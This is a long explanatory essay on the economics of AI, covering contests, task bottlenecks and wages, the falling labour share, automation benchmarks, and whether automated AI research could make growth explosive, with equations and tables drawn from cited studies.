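Contests often produce something useful to outsiders. Firms racing for a patent invent things, lawsuits set precedents that help other people avoid disputes, and a company may have to improve its product to win customers from a rival. In the contest model, AI raises the two firms' combined effort from 50 units to 100 without any extra spending. If each unit is worth 0.2 to outsiders, they gain another 10. But if each unit harms outsiders, as a thin paper takes up a moderator's time, the extra effort leaves them worse off.

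AI can also make a contest fairer. In the model, a tenant who pays twice as much as the landlord for the same legal work wins only a third of the time, even with an equally good case. If AI made legal work equally cheap for both, the tenant would win half the time. The prize would be no larger, but money would have less influence on who gets it.

Turner himself offers a further reply. He expects AI to bring people huge benefits almost for free, which output statistics largely miss. A traveller who used to pay a translator $50 and now uses a free app still gets the translation and keeps the $50, but the statistics record only the translator's lost sale. If AI helps discover a drug, the drug's price falls towards the cost of making it once the patent expires, so it adds little to measured output even if it saves millions of lives. The statistics also miss harms, such as the distress that AI-assisted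 scams cause.

Turner (2017) imagined an extreme version of this in the year 2100, when robots supply most of what people need so cheaply that it hardly counts in measured output. Nearly everything that does count is either a contest or something machines can't do, such as legal battles, housing rents and sports prizes. People in that world could still be much better off than they are today. Turner's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt forecasts of measured growth than to doubt that AI will improve people's lives.

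### How to measure the share that cancels out

Turner admits that the zero-sum share of the economy is hard to measure, because many jobs are only partly contests. A lawyer usually has no opponent when drafting a will but does have one in a divorce, so occupations are too broad a category to measure by. AI companies could instead sample how people use their models and estimate how often someone else is working against the user. The estimate would overstate the waste, since some work against an opponent has useful by-products.

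A better test is what happens after both sides adopt AI. If AI makes divorce cheaper, fees per case should fall. If the extra work cancels out, filings will get longer while fees and settlements stay much the same. Similarly, in advertising, the first company to use AI would gain customers and then lose them as rivals caught up, with no lasting rise in the industry's total sales. For cybersecurity, the most useful figure would be spending on protection plus losses from attacks, as a share of national output. For publishing, it would be the number of new results that other researchers use.

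If such data showed that a third of AI's work was done against an opponent, and that three fifths of that work cancelled out, then a fifth of AI's work would produce nothing. The other four fifths could still raise output. Contests would wipe out the whole gain only if they drew more people and computers away from useful work than AI could make up for, or if they did serious damage, as a successful attack on a hospital does.

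## Whether production will still need human work

AI work that does not cancel out should raise total output. Whether it also raises wages depends mostly on whether production still needs something that only people can do. Optimists and pessimists about wages often agree on this and disagree only about whether such work will remain.

### The slowest of ten tasks

A builder who gets free bricks still has to wait for the electrician. Economists call a task like the wiring a bottleneck or a weak link, because when tasks complement each other, the slowest one limits the whole job. Suppose a product takes ten tasks, and $x_1$ to $x_{10}$ are the amounts of work that go into each. Output is their harmonic mean:

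$$\text{output} = \frac{10}{1/x_1 + 1/x_2 + \dots + 1/x_{10}}$$

At first, ten people do one task each. Every $x$ is 1, output is 1 and each person earns 0.1. Machines then take over nine of the tasks and do them faster.

| Speed of the nine automated tasks | Output | Tenth task's share of output | Pay for the tenth task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92% | 8.4 |
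| Unlimited | 10.0 | 100% | 10.0 |

Suppose ten people each do one of ten tasks, producing 10 in total and earning 1 each, and machines then take over nine of the tasks. Output cannot rise more than tenfold while the tenth task goes at its old speed, however fast the machines get. The person who does that task earns a hundred times as much as before. The nine people the machines replaced earn nothing in this example unless they can learn the tenth task. If all nine learn it, output could reach 100, and each of the ten would earn 10.

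The bottleneck could also be something that workers don't supply. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise research by the economist Benjamin Jones on what would hold back innovation even with unlimited artificial intelligence, such as physical experiments and regulatory approval. Bottlenecks like these limit growth without supporting wages, as would a rare mineral that robots needed.

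The harmonic mean implies an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for other values. If tasks that receive a fraction $s$ of all income become unlimited, output is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

| Tasks that become unlimited | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
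| Software (2% of income) | 1.007 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (a third of income) | 1.14 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nine tasks in ten (90% of income) | 2.2 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti mostly use a value of 0.3, which implies that free and unlimited software would make the American economy less than 1% larger. The results depend heavily on this number, and past data may understate it. When a task becomes very expensive, people often find a way to do without it, as supermarkets did when they had shoppers fetch their own goods. Firms would try much harder to avoid a task that made up nine tenths of their costs.

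### How people could keep most of the income

Bottlenecks can keep labour's share of income high even when machines do nearly everything. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, connect this to Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of slowly improving services to take up more and more of what people spend. In the earlier example, machines did a fraction $b$ of all tasks and people did the rest. With the same elasticity of 0.5, income divides as follows:

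$$\frac{\text{capital's income}}{\text{labour's income}} = \left(\frac{b}{1-b}\right)^2 \times \frac{\text{people}}{\text{machines}}$$

Automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, while building more machines lowers it because what they produce gets cheaper. When machines do half the tasks, labour keeps two thirds of income if there are two machines per person. Keeping that share takes 162 machines per person when machines do 90% of tasks, and about 19,600 when they do 99%. Aghion and colleagues show that these effects can balance. If firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, labour can keep about two thirds of income even as the share of tasks left to people approaches zero.

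Computers give this idea some support. Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, since somebody still has to decide what to calculate. According to his slides for the paper, information technology earns only about 3% to 4.5% of American business income because its price has fallen so fast.

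Jones describes two possible futures. In the explosive one, AI agents automate programming and then most other cognitive work. Billions of virtual researchers then design better chips and robots, which automate physical work too. In the other, AI is "business as usual". American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines and the internet arrived, so AI may just be the latest invention that keeps growth from slowing. Jones thinks explosive growth is possible but would arrive slowly, because nearly all the tasks that hold back production would have to be automated first.

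He and Tonetti simulated both paths. If machines improve as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If they improve everywhere as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (No real economy could do this, so the model must stop being a good description before then.)

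Workers' share of income depends on whether machines eventually do every task. If they do, capital receives all the income. But if 3% of tasks always need people, workers eventually receive all of it. At the slower pace of automation, growth is almost the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so we could learn very little from decades of steady growth about which case we were in.

The simulations rest on a rough estimate of past automation, which Jones and Tonetti made by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated and when. From this, they estimate that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was half as fast as they estimated, that figure falls to 0.1. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner than the simulations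 assume, and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

### What people would earn if computers could do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that a finite amount of computing power can replicate any kind of work, and that computing power keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, from supplementary work, which doesn't need to expand for the economy to grow. He suggests that supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and academic economics.

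If only people did a bottleneck task, it would hold back everything else, and its price would rise until it was worth using computers for it. Computers therefore eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people can work alongside them. A person doing such work then earns the value of the computing power it would take to replace them. If an hour of accounting takes 20 hours of chip time at $2 an hour, an accountant can earn $40 an hour.

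In the ten-task example, ten people can now move freely between tasks, and one unit of computing power can match one person at nine of the ten tasks. In the last two rows, computers can also do the tenth task, but matching a person there takes four units.

| | Output | Pay per person | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No computers | 1 | 0.10 | 100% |
| 900 units, tenth task needs people | 53 | 2.77 | 53% |
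| 9,000 units, tenth task needs people | 92 | 8.42 | 92% |
| 900 units, computers can do every task | 78 | 0.33 | 4% |
| 9,000 units, computers can do every task | 747 | 0.33 | 0.4% |

As long as only people can do the tenth task, a tenfold increase in computing power triples workers' pay. Once computers can do it too, the same increase raises output nearly tenfold but leaves pay at 0.33, the price of four units of computing power. As computing power keeps growing, labour's share of income approaches zero.

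Restrepo nevertheless proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before any automation. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced what they used to, total output in a competitive economy could not rise, so they must already be adding at least as much where they are. The proof assumes that computing power and labour are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needed land, wages could fall, but wages and rents together could not. In the earlier example of 900 machines on the same land, workers' pay halved, but landowners gained more than workers lost.

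Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation at all, while today's economy is already partly automated. The pay of 0.33 in the table is more than three times what people earned without computers, but that would be little comfort to workers, because it is also 88% less than they earned just before computers learned the last task.

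Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing power can replace everything people do. Restrepo argues that enough of it could make up for a missing human touch. For example, a patient might prefer an AI therapist that is always available and as skilled as the best human therapists. Thompson and colleagues reply that sports fans care about human struggle and achievement, which a machine cannot supply. Some work will probably survive for this reason, but it can support wages in general only if people want enough of it to keep most workers busy.

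Restrepo's model allows many people to keep familiar jobs. People might still do hotel work, for example, because the computing power needed to automate it is worth more elsewhere. But pay in those jobs stays below the cost of automating them, so it cannot keep rising with the economy. High employment would therefore be compatible with his prediction and would not by itself show that production still needed people.

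By his figures, the change could also take a while. He puts the world's computing capacity at about $10^{21}$ operations a second and a human brain at $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$, so matching eight billion brains would take between 16 and 23 doublings. This is a very crude guide, because a program may do the same job as a brain with far less computing power, and replacing most workers doesn't require matching every brain. If computing power is the main constraint, wages should adjust gradually. If better software is the constraint, workers can earn high pay for a task until a new program can do it, then lose much of that pay at once.

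### How much freelance work AI can do

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real projects that freelancers had completed for pay. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it in October 2025, collected 240 projects in fields such as architecture, data analysis and video animation. Half had taken a freelancer more than about 11 hours. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human reviewers decide whether its result is at least as good as the freelancer's.

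The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) lists scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The economic effect could be large well before AI can do every project. Suppose a project takes a freelancer ten hours and checking an AI's attempt takes one. At a success rate of 2.5%, trying the AI first takes 10.75 hours of human time on average, so it is not worth doing. At 41.3%, it takes about 6.9 hours, a saving of nearly a third. If AI always succeeded, the hour of checking would be the only human work left, and it would be the bottleneck unless clients trusted the AI enough to skip it.

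The index leaves out physical work and projects that need continuing contact with a client or a team. Its projects come with complete instructions, while much of an office job consists of finding out what somebody wants. The score is therefore not the fraction of remote jobs that AI can do, and it doesn't measure whether firms adopt AI or hire fewer people. But a sixteenfold rise in about a year is hard to reconcile with the assumption that automation of computer-based tasks will continue at the pace of past decades. For this kind of work, Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry simulation looks like the better guide.

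### Why workers' share of income has fallen

In the third quarter of 2026, American employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. International Business Times reported in December 2026 that 2026 would probably be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) gives a different official measure of the labour share, which was 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since 1947. Corporate profit margins reached a record at the same time.

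Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind this gap largely predate the AI boom. He credits a decade of ordinary automation, cost cutting and investment. Jones and Tonetti's data support him, since capital's share of American business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so it can explain almost none of that rise. AI could still have contributed to the fall since then. Daco thinks it has already concentrated gains in fewer firms, and he does not regard 50% as a floor.

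The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024) instead blames slow wage growth on employers' power. It argues that policy choices, including the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage, weakened workers' bargaining position, and that technology played little part. The claim about technology is probably too strong, since the MIT Stone Center found that automation has reduced the real wages of affected workers since 1980. Both causes can operate together, because an employer that doesn't face a union can automate without sharing the savings.

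Stronger unions would help most while employers still need workers. In Restrepo's model, union members would lose their jobs if their union pushed their pay above the cost of the computing power that could replace them.

### Employment in exposed occupations

Evidence on how AI affects jobs is mixed, and most of it concerns AI weaker than what firms can now buy. American occupations well suited to AI gained both jobs and pay between 2019 and 2024. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) collects several other results. In Europe, occupations exposed to AI gained employment before generative AI arrived, especially skilled occupations. In the United States, AI adoption reduced employment in local labour markets. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots spread quickly but had only small effects on earnings and hours in their first years.

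A brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, finds no general collapse in jobs but some evidence of weaker demand for young white-collar workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers, while their older colleagues kept their jobs. According to SIEPR, personnel executives say that AI's effects appear more in merged roles and reduced hiring than in layoffs. Counts of layoffs would therefore miss part of the effect.

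They can also overstate it. In February 2026, the payments company Block announced that it would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000, saying that AI tools meant it needed fewer people. SIEPR thinks some firms that blame AI for layoffs are really freeing up cash for AI investment or correcting for overhiring after the pandemic. In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, Benjamin Jones (2026) uses the Block announcement to argue that bottlenecks and falling prices could leave workers better off even if jobs are lost.

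Radiologists are a common example of workers whose jobs have bottlenecks. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, reports that American radiology residencies reached a record 1,451 positions in 2025, although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Charles Jones explains that radiologists do more than read scans, so automating most of their tasks can raise their pay. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car does the whole job.

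Even for radiologists, the outcome depends on demand. If AI took over three quarters of a radiologist's work, each one could serve four times as many patients, so hospitals would need as many radiologists as before only if the number of scans also quadrupled. If scans only doubled, half the jobs would disappear. The record number of trainees is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an ageing population needs more scans whether or not AI helps to read them.

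The tasks that remain may also be ones that many people can do. Thompson and colleagues cite earlier work by Autor and Thompson showing that wages fall when automation takes over workers' most expert tasks. A taxi driver who spent years learning the streets loses that advantage once anybody can follow directions on a phone, even though somebody still has to drive. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) contrasts a future in which new kinds of expertise become valuable with one in which machines make human expertise economically worthless.

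None of these results supports a strong conclusion yet. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes even robust early findings as weak signals, because firms take years to reorganise and the technology changes while researchers study it.

### Observations that would separate the views

The most direct test is how pay responds when AI gets cheaper. Suppose the cost of machine translation halves. If human translators can then charge more, because each handles more clients and does the part the software cannot, people are still the bottleneck. If their rates fall in step with the software's price, the cost of AI now caps their pay, as Restrepo predicts. It would be strong evidence for his account if pay in an occupation rose, then suddenly fell just as AI became able to do the last of the occupation's tasks.

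New kinds of work matter as much as existing ones. Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reduces the jobs debate to when AI will complete many work tasks reliably and how strongly the economy will create new jobs. To track AI's reliability, researchers could add client meetings and teamwork to tests based on projects like those in the Remote Labor Index. To track job creation, they could record who does the work when firms start new kinds of activity. If firms hire people for most of that work, the historical pattern is holding, but if they give it to AI from the start, growth in new activities will not replace lost jobs.

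Wages outside the office would also help test the bottleneck view. If cognitive work became very cheap, the view predicts higher pay for electricians and nurses, unless displaced office workers crowd into those jobs. The arrival of cheap, capable robots would then test whether physical work was a lasting bottleneck or just the next task to automate.

The labour share is useful mainly when broken down by industry. If weak bargaining power explains its fall, it should fall about as much in industries that barely use AI as in those that use it heavily, and less where unions are strong. If AI is the cause, it should fall mostly in the industries that use AI heavily, and fall further as AI takes over more of the work.

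## Whether automated research will make growth accelerate

New ideas can remove a bottleneck, as when a builder who is always waiting for the electrician gets a house design that needs less wiring. Until recently, people had to come up with nearly all new ideas. If AI took over that work too, ideas might arrive faster every year, and growth would speed up instead of continuing at about 2%.

### Why growth has been steady

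Charles Jones proposed the usual explanation in 1995. Leaving out a constant that sets the units, his equation is

$$\text{new ideas per year} = A^{\phi} \times R$$

Here $A$ is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive they make the economy, and $R$ is research effort. The exponent $\phi$ captures how old ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if they help, as the microscope helped biologists, and negative if the easy discoveries are used up and each new one takes more work. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate:

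$$\text{growth rate of } A = \frac{R}{A^{1-\phi}}$$

As long as $\phi$ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth, because the bottom of the fraction keeps rising. Growth stays constant only if research effort keeps increasing. If $R$ grows at a rate $n$, growth settles at $n/(1-\phi)$. For example, if research effort grows by 4% a year and $\phi$ is −1, the stock of ideas ends up growing by 2% a year. If it grows faster than that, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than research effort, and growth falls back toward 2%.

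*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates how quickly this happens. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort on chips grew by about 6.8% a year while transistor counts grew by about 35%, so $\phi$ is roughly $1 - 6.8/35$, or 0.8. The paper's estimate for the whole American economy works out at about −2.1. With that value and a research workforce growing by 1% a year, long-run growth would be only 0.3% a year. Past growth was faster because a rising share of people became researchers, which cannot continue forever.

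The economy-wide figure may be too pessimistic. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, cites Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half the measured decline to a fall in the average researcher's ability as the profession expanded. But halving the decline would raise $\phi$ only to about −0.55.

### What happens if ideas produce researchers

If AI does the research, better technology could supply more research effort. If $R$ rises in proportion to $A$, new ideas per year are proportional to $A^{\phi} \times A$, so the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\phi}$. Growth then accelerates only if $\phi$ is above zero. The table shows how long each doubling of $A$ takes if the first takes a year.

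| φ | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.1 (whole economy) | 1 year | 4.3 years | 18 years | 79 years |
| −0.5 | 1 year | 1.4 years | 2 years | 2.8 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 0.5 | 1 year | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 0.8 (chips) | 1 year | 6.9 months | 4 months | 2.3 months |

In the last two rows, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that $A$ becomes infinite within four years. Economists call this explosive growth. In practice some physical limit would stop it, but a lot could change before then.

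The case for putting AI software in the lower half of the table is stronger than it is for most technologies. A programmer who halves the computing needed to run an AI researcher can run twice as many on the same chips, so $R$ rises with $A$. Many AI experiments also run on computers in hours or days, whereas a drug trial takes years.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this reasoning in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagined that AI had fully automated AI research and asked whether doubling the total research done so far would more than double the efficiency of AI software. This is equivalent to asking whether $\phi$ is above zero in Jones's equation. Based on past software improvements, they concluded that $\phi$ could be above zero and that progress might accelerate even without more chips.

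The past record is hard to use as evidence for this because AI companies added chips and people at the same time. If software improved eightfold while a company doubled its staff and quadrupled its computing power for experiments, nobody can tell from those totals how much eight times the staff would have achieved on the original chips. Crediting researchers with all the progress overstates $\phi$ for a future in which software improves but the supply of chips doesn't grow.

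More copies of an AI may also fail to provide the help that research needs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes running the same AI more cheaply from making it able to do more of the research. A million copies of a model that writes good code but chooses bad experiments would still mostly run bad experiments. The paper therefore replaces the assumption of full automation with conditions on how fast AI takes over research tasks, a rate people can already observe.

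### Feedback through the rest of the economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one research sector helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if software progress can't sustain itself alone.

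Software and chip improvements can together make growth accelerate even when neither could alone. In a hypothetical case, each doubling of all the research done so far produces 0.6 of a doubling in software efficiency and 0.5 of a doubling in chip performance. The research effort that AI can supply depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, so it doubles 1.1 times, and growth accelerates. If the figure for chips were 0.3, the total would be 0.9 and growth would slow. Spending some of the extra income on more chips could then push the total above 1 again.

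In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues matched to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. They also found that bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. But as the example shows, a modest change in one number can determine whether growth explodes or fades, and economists don't know these numbers well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimating the condition with economic feedback included as a task for future research.

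Growth could accelerate even without much automated research, if machines did all production work and kept getting better at building more machines. In an example from Trammell and Korinek, the number of machines doubles in the first year and triples in the second. The effect of automating research alone is less certain, because diminishing returns may still hold growth back.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about 10% of productivity growth to private research and 50% to workers having more capital. If productivity grows by 2% a year, doubling private research's contribution would add only 0.2 percentage points to that rate. The essay also suggests that output responds about five times as strongly to labour as to research. By its figures, a hundredfold increase in research would raise output by about 70%, while a hundredfold increase in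 labour of every kind would raise it about sixteenfold.

Such figures come from an economy where research effort grew slowly, so they may be a poor guide to an economy where that effort multiplies every year. They also leave out public research and ideas from abroad. But they are a good reason not to equate rapid progress inside AI companies with rapid economic growth. Automated research matters most to national output if it soon leads to machines that can do ordinary work.

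### Assistive tools and autonomous agents

Sytsma's 2025 RAND report compares two extreme futures between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems can do the work of both, and firms can make as many copies as their computing power allows. Research still depends on the number of people in Tool World, as in Jones's original equation, but not in Agent World.

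Across many simulations with different assumptions, Agent World's economy grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's. The median difference was lower, at 2.6 points, because a minority of runs with very fast growth pulled up the average. Sytsma variously describes Agent World's economy in 2045 as between three and nearly four times the size of Tool World's. A steady advantage of 3.8 points would make it only slightly more than twice as large after 20 years, so these figures also depend heavily on the extreme runs, in some of which Agent World's economy was larger by several orders of magnitude.

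Growth was fastest when AI agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce. Partial replacement raised growth much less, as one would expect if the remaining human work were a bottleneck. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew faster because the agents were inefficient and had too little computing power.

Sytsma acknowledges that much of the gap follows from how he defined the two worlds. A future in which only people can do research will normally do worse than one in which machines can do it too. The results are more useful as an estimate of how much a society might give up by restricting AI to tools. He puts this at 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual output, depending on attitudes to risk.

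That price assumes the agents are safe and that society adapts without major costs. If a catastrophe caused by unsafe agents would cost the equivalent of 50 years of current output, an added risk of 2.4% to 5.6% would cancel the whole advantage. Sytsma does not estimate this risk, so his 3.8-point gain applies only to agents that work as intended and cannot show whether building them is worth the risk.

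### How much AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies now provide the most direct evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI does, how well people oversee it and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

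If a project consists of equally long steps done one after another, and AI does 26% of them instantly, the project goes about 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90% of them instantly, it would go ten times as fast. So even a rapid rise in AI's share can have a modest effect at first, then a very large one as the last human steps disappear. But AI can also help with the steps people still lead.

Anthropic has also tested how well Claude chooses what to try next at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's choices were at least as good as the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. These results are more relevant to full automation than the amount of code AI writes, because choosing experiments is one of the tasks most likely to remain a bottleneck.

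An outside evaluation found a larger speed-up than the simple calculation suggests. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, and that faster growth in training computation could not explain the acceleration.

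The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic described its speed-up in August as "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's private indicators. Because 1.97 is just under 2, the two accounts differ less than they seem to.

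The pace of AI progress could have doubled for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that scores on its index of model capabilities had already begun to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. This was roughly when models trained to reason step by step appeared, and AI could do little research by itself then. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, so the newer doubling comes on top of most of the older one. Two doublings in a row look more like continuing acceleration than one does, though a second improvement in training methods could have the same effect.

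### Ideas, people and chips

The size of this effect depends on what AI research needs besides researchers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Anthropic's own estimate implied that doubling progress would require them to work closer to forty times as fast. If these relationships held at higher speeds, making researchers a hundred times as fast would speed up progress about sevenfold by the first estimate and 2.4-fold by the second. Either would be a dramatic change, though far smaller than the change in researchers' speed.

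*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) supports both sides. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Automating the search for ideas would help much less if improvements came mainly from larger training runs.

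Yet Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a company may run thousands of experiments to find a method that lets it train the final model with little computing power. More AI researchers would have more ideas to test, but they would have to share the chips. So Kaplan's evidence makes rapid software progress more plausible, but it doesn't show that this progress could continue on a fixed supply of hardware.

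It also suggests that ideas could spread to followers at a lower cost than many people assumed. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters would therefore do less to slow AI. Another commenter replies that Anthropic's most capable models probably used more than $10^{26}$ operations, which would preserve some of the advantage of having more chips.

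Better measurements would help, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. The most useful experiment for outsiders would hold computing power fixed and compare how quickly teams improve a model with newer and older AI assistants. If the newer assistants' advantage kept growing, computing power would not yet be the main constraint.

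### From discoveries to productivity

In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted that AI would speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields with slow or expensive experiments. If designing a drug takes two years and testing it takes eight, an AI that designs it instantly shortens the process by only a fifth. Fast progress in mathematics would therefore be strong evidence that AI can produce important new ideas, but weak evidence about the pace of progress in medicine or manufacturing.

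A burst of discoveries is also different from continuing acceleration. Suppose $\phi$ is zero and technology is growing by 2% a year. If AI suddenly raises research effort tenfold and holds it there, growth jumps to 20%. After ten years technology has tripled, but growth has fallen below 7%, because the same number of new ideas each year adds to a larger stock. Growth keeps accelerating only if the new ideas keep raising research effort. Mathematical proofs contribute to this only if they help to build better AI or bring in more money to pay for it.

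Faster AI research does not yet appear to have led to unusually fast productivity growth in the United States. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in businesses outside farming had risen 2.1% in a year. This was at the low end of the range over the previous two years and below the 2.8% average of 1995–2004.

That is decent evidence against claims that AI has already transformed the economy, but much weaker evidence about the next few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive work that AI can do grows hundreds of times faster. Suppose people supply 100 units of research effort, growing about 5% a year, and AI supplies one unit, growing tenfold a year. The total would rise from 101 to about 115 in the first year, 210 in the second and 1,116 in the third, so the first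 year's total would be a poor guide to the third's.

The pattern of productivity growth can still help settle the dispute. A rise from 2% to a steady 3% would put AI among the great general-purpose technologies without making growth explosive. Growth of 3%, then 4%, then 6%, well after any recovery from a recession, would be much harder to explain without a feedback loop. If AI led nearly all AI research for several years and productivity growth still stayed near 2%, either $\phi$ would be lower than Eth and Davidson thought or the rest of the economy would be limiting the gains.

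### Faster growth for whom

Acceleration would greatly increase total output, but Jones's equation has no term for who owns the ideas or the machines. If output grew by 5.8% a year instead of 2%, in line with Sytsma's average difference, after 20 years it would be a little more than twice what it would have been at 2%. Workers who would have kept 60% of income under slower growth would be better off under faster growth only if they kept at least 29%. Trammell and Korinek find that workers' share falls towards zero under full automation, though wages could still rise.

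Even the owners might have to wait for much of the gain. The economic feedback that Davidson and colleagues describe is strongest when people put new income into research and equipment. If output doubled from 100 to 200 while the share invested rose from 20% to 50%, consumption would increase only from 80 to 100. Giving up consumption now could make sense for people who expect to share the later output, but not for those who have no claim on it.

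Faster growth also leaves less time to arrange such claims. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast, with the Cuban Missile Crisis lasting 31 hours. If decades of economic change arrived in a few years, legislatures and courts would similarly have too little time to respond, and a leading country could pull far ahead of its rivals before the countries agreed on how to share anything. A pension fund that takes 20 years to build up would be ample protection if automation were slow, but could arrive much too late if it were explosive.
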